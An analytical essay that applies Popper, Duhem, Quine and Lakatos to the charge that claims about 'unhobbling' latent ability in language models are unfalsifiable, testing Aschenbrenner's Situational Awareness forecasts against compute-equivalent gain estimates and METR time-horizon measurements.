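# The charge that unhobbling claims about language models are unfalsifiable

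## How a failed test can be explained away

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give wrong answers. Users who complain often hear that the question was at fault, and that the model will answer correctly if they ask again, ask more precisely, or tell it to look harder. Sometimes this works, and people then disagree about whether the wrong answer showed that the model could not do the task or only that nobody had yet asked it properly.

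Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT method for checking online claims, set out the second view carefully in September 2025. Simon Willison's *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (2025) summarises his main example, in which Google's AI mode, a search page that answers in prose, usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally repeated it. Caulfield's remedy was a neutral follow-up, which he calls a "sorting prompt", asking for the evidence for and against this being a real photo of Shirley Slade, an American pilot of the Second World War. The answer began without taking a side and concluded that the photo was a fake. Caulfield does not count the earlier wrong answers as hallucinations, meaning material the model made up, because they correctly summarised web pages that contained misinformation. He says that a supposedly wrong response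 is often "merely a first pass at describing the beliefs out there" (quoted in kau.sh's *sorting prompt*), and that a second pass almost always does better, provided the user does not push the model toward one answer.

Much of this can be tested. Caulfield names the kind of follow-up he means, asks for neutral wording, and says "almost always", which would be false if neutral second passes regularly left the answers no better. That month, in his newsletter *The End(s) of Argument*, he also denied that iteration works only for users who already know the right answer and can keep asking until it turns up. A very small test persuaded him that "Are you sure?" is a bad follow-up. Without commitments like these, the same reply could explain away any wrong answer, because one could always say that the user should have tried a third pass, another wording, or another tool.

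A much larger claim about language models has the same form. Its advocates hold that the models already have a good part of the general ability they fail to show, and that prompts, tools, memory or further training will release it. The term *unhobbling*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, means removing a constraint that supposedly keeps a model from using ability it already has. *Latent ability* is ability that a model has but does not show under the conditions of the test. An *add-on* is anything people supply to release that ability, such as a prompt, a tool, more computation per answer, further training, or a *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tools and manages its steps.

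Critics charge that the unhobbling claim is unfalsifiable. If an advocate can blame every failure on some constraint that nobody has yet removed, then no result could count against the claim, and it gives no information about what to expect. The charge is partly right, and working out which part requires some philosophy of science.

### What the bare claim rules out

Critics who call a claim unfalsifiable are borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted a way to tell empirical science from everything else. A claim is *falsifiable* if at least one possible observation would contradict it. Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) compares laws of nature to prohibitions. For example, the law of the conservation of energy can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine", and a single working machine would refute it.

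Observation cannot refute a statement that something exists if the statement sets no limit on where or when. Popper called such statements purely existential and gave the example "there are white ravens". No number of black raven sightings contradicts it, because a white one may exist where nobody has looked, and nobody can search the whole world for all time.

The unhobbling claim in its barest form belongs here. Let *a* stand for any add-on, and let S(*a*) mean that a given model, supplied with *a*, does a given task. The advocate then holds

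∃*a* S(*a*): there is some add-on with which the model succeeds,

and a flat sceptic holds the negation,

∀*a* ¬S(*a*): whatever the add-on, the model fails.

The advocate claims that some add-on will release the ability, and the sceptic claims that none ever will. A single success would prove the advocate right and refute the sceptic. No number of failures could settle the question, because there is always another add-on to try. The critics are therefore right that the advocate's bare claim is unfalsifiable. The sceptic's claim is falsifiable, although failed tests can't prove it.

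Showing that a claim is unfalsifiable does not show that it is false. Popper did not think such claims meaningless, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed that a theory may begin with no testable consequences and acquire them later. His example was Copernicus's sun-centred universe. A critic who establishes the charge has therefore shown that failures so far are no evidence against latent ability *as the advocate has stated it*, but not that the ability is missing.

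The bare claim is also too easy to prove. If anything can count as an add-on, a file containing the answers would qualify, as would a person typing them in. Success with such an add-on would make the claim true without showing whether the model had any ability for the add-on to release. To make the claim about the model, an advocate has to limit the add-ons, and any limit that makes the claim more interesting also makes it easier to test.

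Popper considered the objection that physical science seems to contain plain existence claims, such as the claim that there is an element with atomic number 72. He answered that all attempts to find the element, hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which told chemists what to look for. Popper added in a later note that an existence claim is never falsifiable on its own, but one that belongs to a larger theory may add to what the theory rules out. An advocate of unhobbling can fairly give critics a similar reply, that the claim comes with an account of what holds the models back. The reply is good to the extent that the account exists and has testable consequences.

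The clearest example comes from astronomy. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's mechanics implied it should. Someone could have said that an unseen body somewhere was disturbing it, and no search could have contradicted them. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams each calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to cause the disturbance, so observers could look there and might find nothing. In 1846 astronomers looked near the place Le Verrier gave and found Neptune.

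### Several suspects for every failure

Suppose an advocate replaces the bare claim with a definite one, that a particular model can do a particular task, and the model then fails. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science writing around 1900, explained why such a failure doesn't by itself show that the claim is false. He argued that a hypothesis yields no prediction on its own. To get one, a physicist has to add beliefs about the instruments, the surroundings and much else, so if the prediction fails, he learns that something in the whole collection is wrong, but not what.

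Duhem's best-known illustration, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, concerns light. Newton's followers took light to be a stream of fast particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Many physicists concluded that the particle theory was false. Duhem objected that the experiment showed only that at least one of the propositions from which Newton's followers derived the speed of light in water was false. The error might have been in an assumption about how water acts on the particles, rather than in the idea that light consists of particles. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a particle optics that agreed with Foucault's result.

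Philosophers call the added beliefs *auxiliary hypotheses*. For a language model that fails a test, a short version of the collection looks like this:

1. The model has the ability.
2. The prompt was adequate.
3. The output limit, the cap on how much text the model may produce, did not bind.
4. The scoring was right.

If all four are true, the model gives the right answer. It gave a wrong one. Therefore the four are not all true.

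The inference is valid. Four statements make sixteen combinations of true and false, and the wrong answer rules out only the one in which all four are true. In eight of the other fifteen, the model lacks the ability, and in seven it has the ability but something else went wrong. These counts don't show how likely each combination is, which determines how far a failure should lower anyone's confidence that the model has the ability. The sceptic rejects line 1 and the advocate rejects line 2, 3 or 4, and neither makes a mistake in logic. A real test would have a longer list, including the assumptions that the sample was not unlucky and the question was not badly worded.

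Sceptics need auxiliary hypotheses too. The claim that a model lacks an ability predicts failure only if we also assume, for example, that the question and its answer were not in the training text and that the prompt gave no hints. When the model succeeds, a sceptic can reject one of these assumptions instead of the claim. He can say that the model had seen the puzzle before, and he may well be right. One success logically refutes the claim that no add-on will ever enable a model to do a task, but people first have to agree that the success was of the relevant kind.

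In the case of Uranus, the collection included Newton's laws, the positions and masses of the known bodies, and the assumption that there were only seven planets. Le Verrier rejected that assumption.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made Duhem's argument much stronger by extending it from physical theory to all beliefs, including logic and mathematics, though textbooks run the two names together. He pictured our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so when an experience conflicts with the web, we have a wide choice of what to revise. For example, if a walk down Elm Street seems to contradict a person's belief that there are brick houses there, he might give up the belief, or decide that he is on another street, that brick does not look as he thought, or, in the last resort, that he is hallucinating. He could keep a belief that mattered enough to him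 "come what may". Duhem expected a physicist's "good sense" to tell him when to abandon a hypothesis, whereas Quine appealed to habits and preferences, above all a preference for the revision that disturbs the fewest and least central beliefs.

On Quine's view, the charge against unhobbling is too broad if it says only that an advocate could always blame a constraint, because anyone in any subject could always blame something. The philosopher Larry Laudan made a related complaint about writers who infer from Duhem and Quine that evidence does not settle scientific disputes. He argued that they start from a weak and fairly trivial claim, that logic alone does not dictate which belief to give up, and move to a far stronger one about the limits of evidence and reason. The critic of unhobbling has to avoid the same mistake and ask whether advocates have defended their claim as Le Verrier defended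 Newton's theory, or as the man on Elm Street defends his belief by deciding that he must be hallucinating.

### Popper's rule, and the planet nobody found

Popper accepted that a failed prediction counts against the theory and the conditions assumed in the test, taken together. He also listed ways to rescue a theory from any result. A defender can add a hypothesis just to explain the result, quietly change what a term means, or doubt the experimenter's competence or honesty. As a last resort, the defender can fault the theoretician for failing to see that the result will one day be derived from the theory.

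These moves have counterparts in arguments about language models. "The prompt was bad" may be a hypothesis added only to explain the failure. Someone who decides after the test that "reasoning" never meant solving puzzles of that sort has changed the definition of a term, and sceptics do this when a model passes as readily as advocates do when it fails. "The researchers did not know how to use the model" casts doubt on the experimenter. "A later add-on will fix it" closely resembles the appeal to a future derivation, and Popper held that a bare appeal of that kind can be disregarded.

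Since these moves are always available, Popper concluded that nobody can tell from a theory's wording whether it is falsifiable, because that depends on what people do when a test goes against it. He quoted the chemist Joseph Black, from lectures published in 1803, after Black's death: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." Popper proposed a rule that defenders may change an auxiliary hypothesis to save a theory only if the change makes the theory more testable, so that it rules out more than before. A change that predicts nothing new and only restores agreement with the failed test is an *ad hoc rescue*.

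The Neptune hypothesis passes easily. Newton's mechanics with seven planets made no prediction about the patch of sky where Neptune was found. Adding an eighth planet produced one, which anyone with a good enough telescope could check.

Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifted in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain with the bodies then known. He proposed another unseen planet between Mercury and the Sun, called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the first satisfactory explanation of the shift. It needed no extra planet, because the error this time was in Newton's theory.

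Le Verrier's reasoning was the same for both planets, so it could not be used to tell which one was real. The Vulcan hypothesis predicted where the planet would be, and astronomers could search there and find nothing, so it was not an ad hoc rescue. It would have become ad hoc if its defenders had answered each failed search by supposing that the planet was a little darker or smaller than they had thought, until the hypothesis allowed for every possible search result. Popper distinguished rescues that can be checked from those that cannot, and a legitimate rescue may still turn out to be wrong.

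An explanation for a failed test can be correct without proving the theory it saves. Astronomers explained Uranus's unexpected orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and they found Neptune close to where Newton's theory predicted, yet the theory was false. If a model improves sharply once it has the tool that an advocate said it was missing, the advocate was right about that model. The general thesis about how much unused ability language models have will need more than one such success to support it.

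An advocate might deny the second line of the schema, "the prompt was adequate". If she adds only that a better prompt must exist, no failed test can refute her, as with the claim about white ravens. If she instead predicts that the same model will correctly answer at least eight of ten fresh questions of the same kind with *this* rewritten prompt, her claim can be tested. Her objection to the old prompt can also be tested without involving the disputed ability, by trying that prompt on a task everyone agrees the model can do. If the model fails there too, that is evidence, apart from the original failure, that the prompt was bad. This second check is an *independent test*. Neptune passed such a test when astronomers, who had inferred it from its effect on Uranus, saw it through a telescope.

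Popper allowed one exception. If nobody can repeat an observation, it is harmless to say that it may have been an error. For example, there is no need to build a theory of prompting to explain a single garbled answer from a model that normally answers well. Dismissing a failure this way is no longer harmless when the failure happens every time.

Popper also had to retreat on one of his own examples of a bad rescue, the proposal by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving bodies shrink in the direction of their motion. It explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Popper wrote that the proposal had no falsifiable consequences. Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that it has some, and Popper conceded the mistake in a footnote. He suggested that the case might still illustrate *degrees*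 of being ad hoc, since the proposal is less testable than special relativity. Most of the excuses people make for language models also fall somewhere in the middle. "It needed more time to think" is vaguer than a claim that names a budget and predicts a score, but it still has some testable content.

Philosophers have raised harder objections to the rule. Hilary Putnam argued that the statements linking a theory to a prediction are often general claims themselves, so scientists can't tell from a failed prediction whether the theory or the linking claim is wrong. He also argued that working scientists always begin by assuming the linking claim is at fault. If so, an advocate who first suspects the prompt is doing what any physicist would do. Popper eventually accepted that adjusting auxiliary hypotheses is a normal part of science, and tried only to distinguish the adjustments made solely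 to avoid a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls this a major alteration in his position, and reports that some critics think it shows that falsificationism fares no better than the doctrine it replaced.

The independent test of the prompt also has auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the easy task was as easy as everyone thought. Someone can dispute those too, which leads to a regress. Popper's answer was that testing has to stop at some statement that the people involved agree to accept, as a trial stops at a jury's verdict, though they can reopen the matter if they have reason to. In a dispute about a language model, the two sides need to agree on the questions and the scoring before they see the answers, because without that agreement there is no result for them to accept.

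I think Popper's rule survives these objections as a working standard, but not as the sharp line he first drew.

### Judging a run of rescues

Popper's rule applies to one rescue at a time, but the argument over unhobbling is about a long series of them. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who joined Popper's department at the London School of Economics, developed a way to judge a series. He thought Popper was too strict. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's perihelion did not shift as Newton's theory predicted, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong.

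In Lakatos's account, scientists develop *research programmes* over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme has a hard core of central theses, which its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust or replace when a prediction fails. The hard core often has no observable consequences by itself. Newton's laws alone, for example, do not determine what anyone will see in the night sky. On this view, it is not a flaw that "language models have latent general ability" predicts nothing by itself, and a critic who points out only this has described a common feature of hard cores.

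Lakatos judged a programme by how its protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses changes. He called a programme *progressive* if each new version predicts some fact that the previous version did not, and some of those predictions come true. He called it *degenerating* if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. One of his examples of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet. His example of degeneration was Marxism, whose bold early predictions failed and whose later auxiliary hypotheses he described as "all cooked up after the event".

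Lakatos, at least at first, counted a prediction as new only if it didn't follow from a rival programme or from conventional wisdom. Much of what passes for evidence about unhobbling fails this requirement. Most sceptics also expect next year's models to score higher than this year's, if only because developers will have trained them further, so higher scores don't help settle the dispute. A more useful prediction is that a particular model will go from failing a task to passing it when the only change is a notepad to write on. A sceptic who thinks the model lacks the ability would reject that prediction, so the result would favour one side.

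An advocate might object that Lakatos is too lenient on critics, since an outright sceptic also has a hard core and can spend years adjusting the assumptions that protect it. The objection is sound. A sceptic who explains away each success must also have predicted something along the way.

Lakatos held that a programme's scientific standing is a matter of degree, that it changes over time, and that a degenerating programme can recover. The weak point of his standard is that it sets no deadline for recovery. Critics can use it to argue that advocates of unhobbling have been explaining failures after the event for some years, but not that the programme is finished. Advocates can continue in good conscience as long as they admit the programme's record, which consists of particular failures, the excuses given for them, and what happened when somebody checked those excuses.

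When someone blames a model's failure on a constraint, a reader can check whether evidence other than the failure itself supports the constraint, and whether anyone stated the expected gain in advance, naming the model, the add-on, the task and the size of the improvement. An explanation can pass one check and fail the other. A log may show that a model's answer broke off at the output limit, which is independent evidence for the constraint, even though nobody had predicted how much a higher limit would help. Or an advocate may correctly predict a gain from extra training without any evidence that the old model had the ability and was merely unable to use it. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune passed both checks, because he gave the planet's position beforehand and observers then saw it.

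## The unhobbling forecast in "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. On 4 June 2024, after leaving the company, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about where AI was heading. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay relied on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. The essay's unhobbling claim deserves that scrutiny.

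In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argues that by 2027 AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). He bases this forecast on the sum of three kinds of progress. The first two are training models with more compute (arithmetic operations) and finding better algorithms that get the same result from less compute. He estimates that each adds about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a threefold increase. The third is unhobbling, which he calls the hardest to quantify.

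Aschenbrenner's example of a hobbled model is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He compares it to a smart high-school student and says it still fails at some tasks, mostly because of obvious constraints. "The raw intelligence is (mostly) there," he writes. He asks readers to imagine answering a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind. They would do badly, but much better with scratch paper. Until about 2022, most people had language models answer at once. Chain-of-thought prompting then gave the models something like scratch paper by getting them to write out their reasoning before answering.

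Several other gains had already happened when he wrote. With a harness, the weaker GPT-3.5 beat a bare GPT-4 on the HumanEval coding problems. On SWE-bench, a test of real software-engineering tasks, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent, and the Devin agent's harness raised that to between 14 and 23 percent. Further post-training raised GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from about 50 to 72 percent. He also counts tools such as a web browser, and the increase in how much text a model can take in at once, from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3 to more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

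His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR tested GPT-4 on tasks that require a model to work as an agent, taking many steps on its own. The base model, which had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, succeeded at 5 percent of them. The post-trained version that OpenAI released succeeded at 20 percent. By the time of the essay, better post-training, tools and harnesses had raised the figure to nearly 40 percent. The base model stayed the same throughout, so extra pretraining can't explain the rise.

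An advocate can fairly cite this as evidence. Anyone who said in 2023 that no add-on would get GPT-4 past 20 percent on those tasks was wrong. But post-training, tools and harnesses all changed in the last step, so the totals don't show how much each contributed. The model also still failed more than 60 percent of the tasks, and the forecast is about those remaining failures.

Aschenbrenner listed constraints that still held models back in 2024 and expected them to be removed, as earlier ones had been. Models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, could not work independently on a problem for a day or a week, and knew little about the user or the user's company. He offered these only as examples, so an advocate could always add another. In an addendum, though, he wrote that unhobblings are "likely finite", which implies that people could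 in principle run out of constraints to blame.

### The charge of plausible deniability

A self-described AI pessimist criticized this part of the essay in *Questionable narratives of Situational Awareness*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and later on LessWrong. The critic points out that GPT-4 plainly is not at the level of a smart high-school student in many respects. Aschenbrenner can agree, say that the intelligence is there, and blame every shortcoming on hobbling, which the critic calls a way to provide "plausible deniability".

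The critic also calls the move a "soft retreat" from the strong claim that AI *is* at the level of a smart high-school student to the weaker claim that it *could be* if somebody unhobbled it. On this reading, the labels in Aschenbrenner's chart (preschooler for GPT-2, elementary schooler for GPT-3, smart high schooler for GPT-4) fit hypothetical unhobbled versions of the models, not the ones people have used.

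This criticism goes a little too far. Aschenbrenner bases the labels partly on what the models had done, such as GPT-4's scores on the SAT and Advanced Placement exams, where it beat most high-school students. He also calls the comparison with children "highly imperfect". But the critic is right that the labels mix what a model has done with what its owner believes it could do, and that a reader of the chart can't tell the two apart.

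The critic makes a better argument by testing a prediction. Aschenbrenner describes AI research as fairly straightforward. If that is right, and if current models are as capable as smart high-school students, then ten thousand copies working at once should be able to do some of it. They could not, so the critic concludes that one of the assumptions is false. The critic expects Aschenbrenner to blame hobbling again, and considers that answer vague.

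"Situational Awareness" makes its unhobbling claim less vague by arguing that GPT-4 could think coherently for only some hundreds of tokens, the equivalent of a few minutes' work, before it lost track or got stuck. Ten thousand workers with that limit would not get far with a research project. One can test this explanation independently by giving the model an easy task with many steps and checking whether it breaks down at about the stated length.

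The critic applies the phrase "not falsifiable" to superintelligence, not to hobbling. The passage contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Physicists could test the theory of the chain reaction by assembling a critical mass of uranium, and did so during the Manhattan Project. But the critic writes that nobody can prove that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, will not happen. This is true of a forecast without a date, which is a purely existential claim like the one about white ravens. The complaint about hobbling is closer to Popper's complaint about ad hoc rescues.

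In the piece's footnotes and comments, the critic accepts that chain of thought and harnesses make models better, but doubts that the gains will keep growing exponentially. The critic adds that longer context and post-training usually mean training a new model, so describing them as unlocking an old one is misleading. The critic would be "very surprised" if any of these methods gave GPT-2 or GPT-4 even a preschooler's ability to plan its own learning. That is a prediction of sorts, but the critic gives no test for whether a model has this ability.

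One commenter replied that Aschenbrenner's units were clear enough, because people can count the operations used in training and estimate an add-on's value by asking how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. The commenter granted that such estimates are "hand-wavy and hard to measure" but said this did not mean the gains were not real. The critic answered that some of the parts may be measurable but the combined total is not.

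### Converting a gain into training compute

The commenter was describing the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as an add-on. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare add-ons that help with different things. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general-knowledge test may reflect very different improvements, but both can be measured by the extra training compute needed to match them.

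They calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its score *p* on some test without the add-on.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, this time with the add-on.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the add-on would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

The curve *f* of test score against training compute usually rises. An add-on raises the score at a given amount of compute, so the same score takes less training and the curve shifts left. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains gains from better software in general as this kind of shift. The compute-equivalent gain is the size of the shift at the score the add-on reaches, or *f*⁻¹(*p\**)/*C*.

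Davidson and colleagues searched other people's results for cases where a small model with an add-on beat a larger model without it, and trained no models themselves. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the add-on helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. This sets a lower limit on the gain without requiring the full curve of performance against training compute.

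One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its developers trained it further, with about 0.1 percent of the original compute, to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a calendar and a translation system. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, a little over 20 times Toolformer's 1.5 × 10²². On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement despite having a translation system, so the gain there was a factor of 1, meaning none.

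Their estimates for chain of thought vary even more. On two sets of maths word problems, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters improved more from chain of thought than from being scaled up to 540 billion parameters, which gives a gain of about 9, the ratio of the two sizes. They got much smaller figures when they repeated the estimate with data from newer models on mostly non-mathematical tests.

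| Add-on | What the test covered | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Factual knowledge, maths, dates | More than 20 |
| Toolformer's tools | Question answering | More than 7 |
| Toolformer's tools | Translation | 1 (no gain) |
| Chain of thought, PaLM | Maths word problems | About 9 |
| Chain of thought, PaLM | Joining letters from a list of words | More than 67 |
| Chain of thought, newer models | Seven tests, including general knowledge, science and logic | 1.2 to 2 |

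The table is a partial answer to the critic. The claim "Chain of thought will be worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute on this test" can turn out false, and it would have been false on most of the tests in the last row. The unit needed to state such a claim in advance existed before Aschenbrenner wrote "Situational Awareness".

It also shows why "the gain from chain of thought" means little without a named task. Aschenbrenner does name the kind of problem, writing that chain of thought can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute "on math/reasoning problems", which is close to the PaLM figure. He then cites the survey for typical gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues say that most of the add-ons they studied gave gains of more than 5 times and some more than 20, while Epoch AI's own summary, under the same title, gives a range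 of 5 to 20 for some of them. The difference between 20 and 30 hardly matters, because the gain from a single add-on can be anywhere from 1 to 67 times.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in these numbers. Researchers who publish a new add-on tend to report the tests on which it does well, and Davidson and colleagues keep the highest estimate found on each test unless there is a reason to reject it. The calculation also assumes that developers trained the larger model efficiently. The largest version of PaLM was undertrained for its size, which made it easier to beat than an efficiently trained model of the same size, and Davidson and colleagues say their figure for chain of thought on PaLM is an overestimate.

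The score can also be misleadingly large. If more training barely improves results on a test, even a small improvement from an add-on corresponds to an enormous amount of training. When the researchers fitted a curve to the results of Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers, they got an estimate of 1.2 million for one combination of add-ons on the MATH test. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. The score can also be too low. On a set of algebra questions, the estimate for chain of thought was 0.05, as if it had made the model much worse, although it raised the test score of the model with 175 billion parameters by more than ten points. The estimate is meaningless because that model had scored below one with 52 billion parameters on those questions.

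One of Aschenbrenner's examples looks weaker in this light. He cites InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and notes that human raters liked a small InstructGPT as much as a model without this training that was more than 100 times larger. Davidson and colleagues call this measure overly optimistic because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please human raters. They found little or no gain on many other language tests, though the small model beat one 130 times its size on three of them.

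Aschenbrenner expects the largest improvements from turning chatbots into agents, but Davidson and colleagues say that the compute-equivalent gain is not meaningful for many agent harnesses. A bare language model can't run code, browse the web or store memories, so no amount of pretraining would let it match an agent that can, and there is no *C′* to estimate. For the same reason, an agent's success is weak evidence of the model's latent ability. When Toolformer gets a sum right with a calculator, the calculator does the arithmetic, and the model shows only that it has learned when to use it.

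All of these figures came after the fact. Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that use a single family of models and choose the tests beforehand. Epoch AI later ran a similar experiment on training algorithms, which are not add-ons in the sense used here. For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its researchers trained a scaled-down GPT-2 with and without several published improvements and compared how much compute each version needed to predict a fixed body of text equally well. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on a prompt or a harness.

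### What ten thousand times more thinking would be worth

Aschenbrenner comes closest to a numerical prediction when he writes about how long a model thinks. He calls the unused potential a "test-time compute overhang", where test-time compute is the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. He estimates that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the hundreds of tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amount to a few minutes of work. A hundred thousand or more is about a working week, and millions are several months. Going from hundreds to millions is a 10,000-fold increase. The forum critic objects that he gives no source for 100 tokens a minute, and that human thought is more than an inner monologue. Aschenbrenner calls the number a rough estimate, and the argument about training compute does not depend on it.

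For that argument he turned to the board game Hex, in which researchers had measured how much extra thinking makes up for less training. In that game a programme needed about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation per move to play as well as one with a single order of magnitude more training. Written as a formula, if *T* is the factor by which thinking grows and *E* the equivalent factor for training, then

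*E* = *T*^(1/1.2).

With *T* = 10,000, this gives an *E* of about 2,150. Aschenbrenner rounds it down to 1,000, which he says would be very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He attaches two conditions to the claim. The relationship found in Hex has to hold for language models, and someone has to find a way to make a model use millions of tokens without losing track. If the gain turned out much smaller, he could say that one of these conditions had not been met. But researchers can test the exchange rate separately and at small sizes, which weakens that defense. They could let one model think for 10, 100 and 1,000 times longer and measure how much more training other models need to match it.

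The figures from Davidson and colleagues allow a rough check, but they predate the essay, so a match wouldn't count as a successful prediction. Chain of thought uses up to 10 times as much compute per answer, which at the Hex rate should be equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in training compute. The measured equivalent was about ninefold for PaLM on maths word problems and at most twofold on the seven tests in the table's last row. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode writes many candidate programs for a coding problem and submits a few. With 1,000 times as many candidates, a small version beat one trained with about 100 times as much compute. The gain was therefore equivalent to at least a 100-fold increase in training compute, which is compatible with the roughly 300-fold increase implied by the Hex rate.

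So the rate from Hex is about right for some kinds of problem and far too generous for others. Writing a million programs worked for AlphaCode because the problem statements included example tests, which let it discard most of the bad candidates automatically. Hex is similar because its rules determine who has won. Aschenbrenner had in mind months of connected work on a project, which seldom comes with a test that rejects a bad idea straight away. The evidence from before June 2024 supports extrapolating his figure to problems whose answers a computer can check, but not much further.

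The broader prediction in "Situational Awareness" held up better than the number. The essay said that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) might teach models to notice their mistakes, make plans and search for solutions. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought, and other developers soon followed with their own "reasoning models". "Situational Awareness" had named both the constraint and the kind of training that would loosen it before these models came out, so this prediction was not an excuse invented after a failure.

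However, these models do not establish his exchange rate. A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and also thinks for longer, so comparing the two can't show what the longer thinking is worth by itself. The "small amount" of training is also in doubt. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of tasks that AI agents can do, estimates that this length is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. On that account, part of the recent speed comes from developers rapidly increasing spending on a kind of training that used to be cheap. Aschenbrenner wrote that unhobbling often uses only a fraction of the compute that pretraining does, but that description fits less well as spending on reinforcement learning rises.

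In the main text of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner says that the model already has most of the raw capability for long projects and needs only "a few extra skills on top". He adds in a footnote that it has not learned those skills because the internet contains hardly any examples of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work, and that learning them will take a new kind of training. Whether such training releases an existing ability or adds a new one is a separate dispute.

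### A colleague by the end of 2027

The most concrete outcome the essay forecasts is what Aschenbrenner calls a "drop-in remote worker", which a company would take on like a new employee. The worker would read internal documents, message colleagues, join video calls, use the same software as everyone else and, when given a large project, do the equivalent of several weeks' work without help. He expects something like this by the end of 2027. Unlike most writers on the subject, he also describes how the forecast could fail: unhobbling might not go that far, leaving us "stuck with merely expert chatbots".

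The forecast in "Situational Awareness" is falsifiable because Aschenbrenner has said in advance that he will have been wrong if, at the end of 2027, the best systems can only answer questions, however expertly. As of October 2026, nearly fifteen months remain.

The evidence that bears on it most directly is METR's measurement of *time horizons*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025,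 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold each year. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By a rough calculation, if the best agents had a 16-hour horizon that month and the doubling continued at the same pace, the horizon would pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, around March 2027, well before Aschenbrenner's deadline.

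The calculation is weaker support for him than it looks, because a two-week horizon on these tasks would not make a model a remote worker. METR cautions that even an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields may be much longer or shorter. The tasks are also tidier than real work, with a clear goal that a computer can check. In METR's research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program scored it.

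The remaining reason concerns the constraint that Aschenbrenner put first, which he called the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago, has read nothing and has met nobody. METR designs its tasks to require no background knowledge, and says that its two-hour tasks are what a new employee or a freelancer with little context could do in two hours. A person who already knows the project may need much less time. The test therefore doesn't measure whether agents have overcome the onboarding problem. An agent could reach a horizon of several weeks and still be unable to learn how a particular company works.

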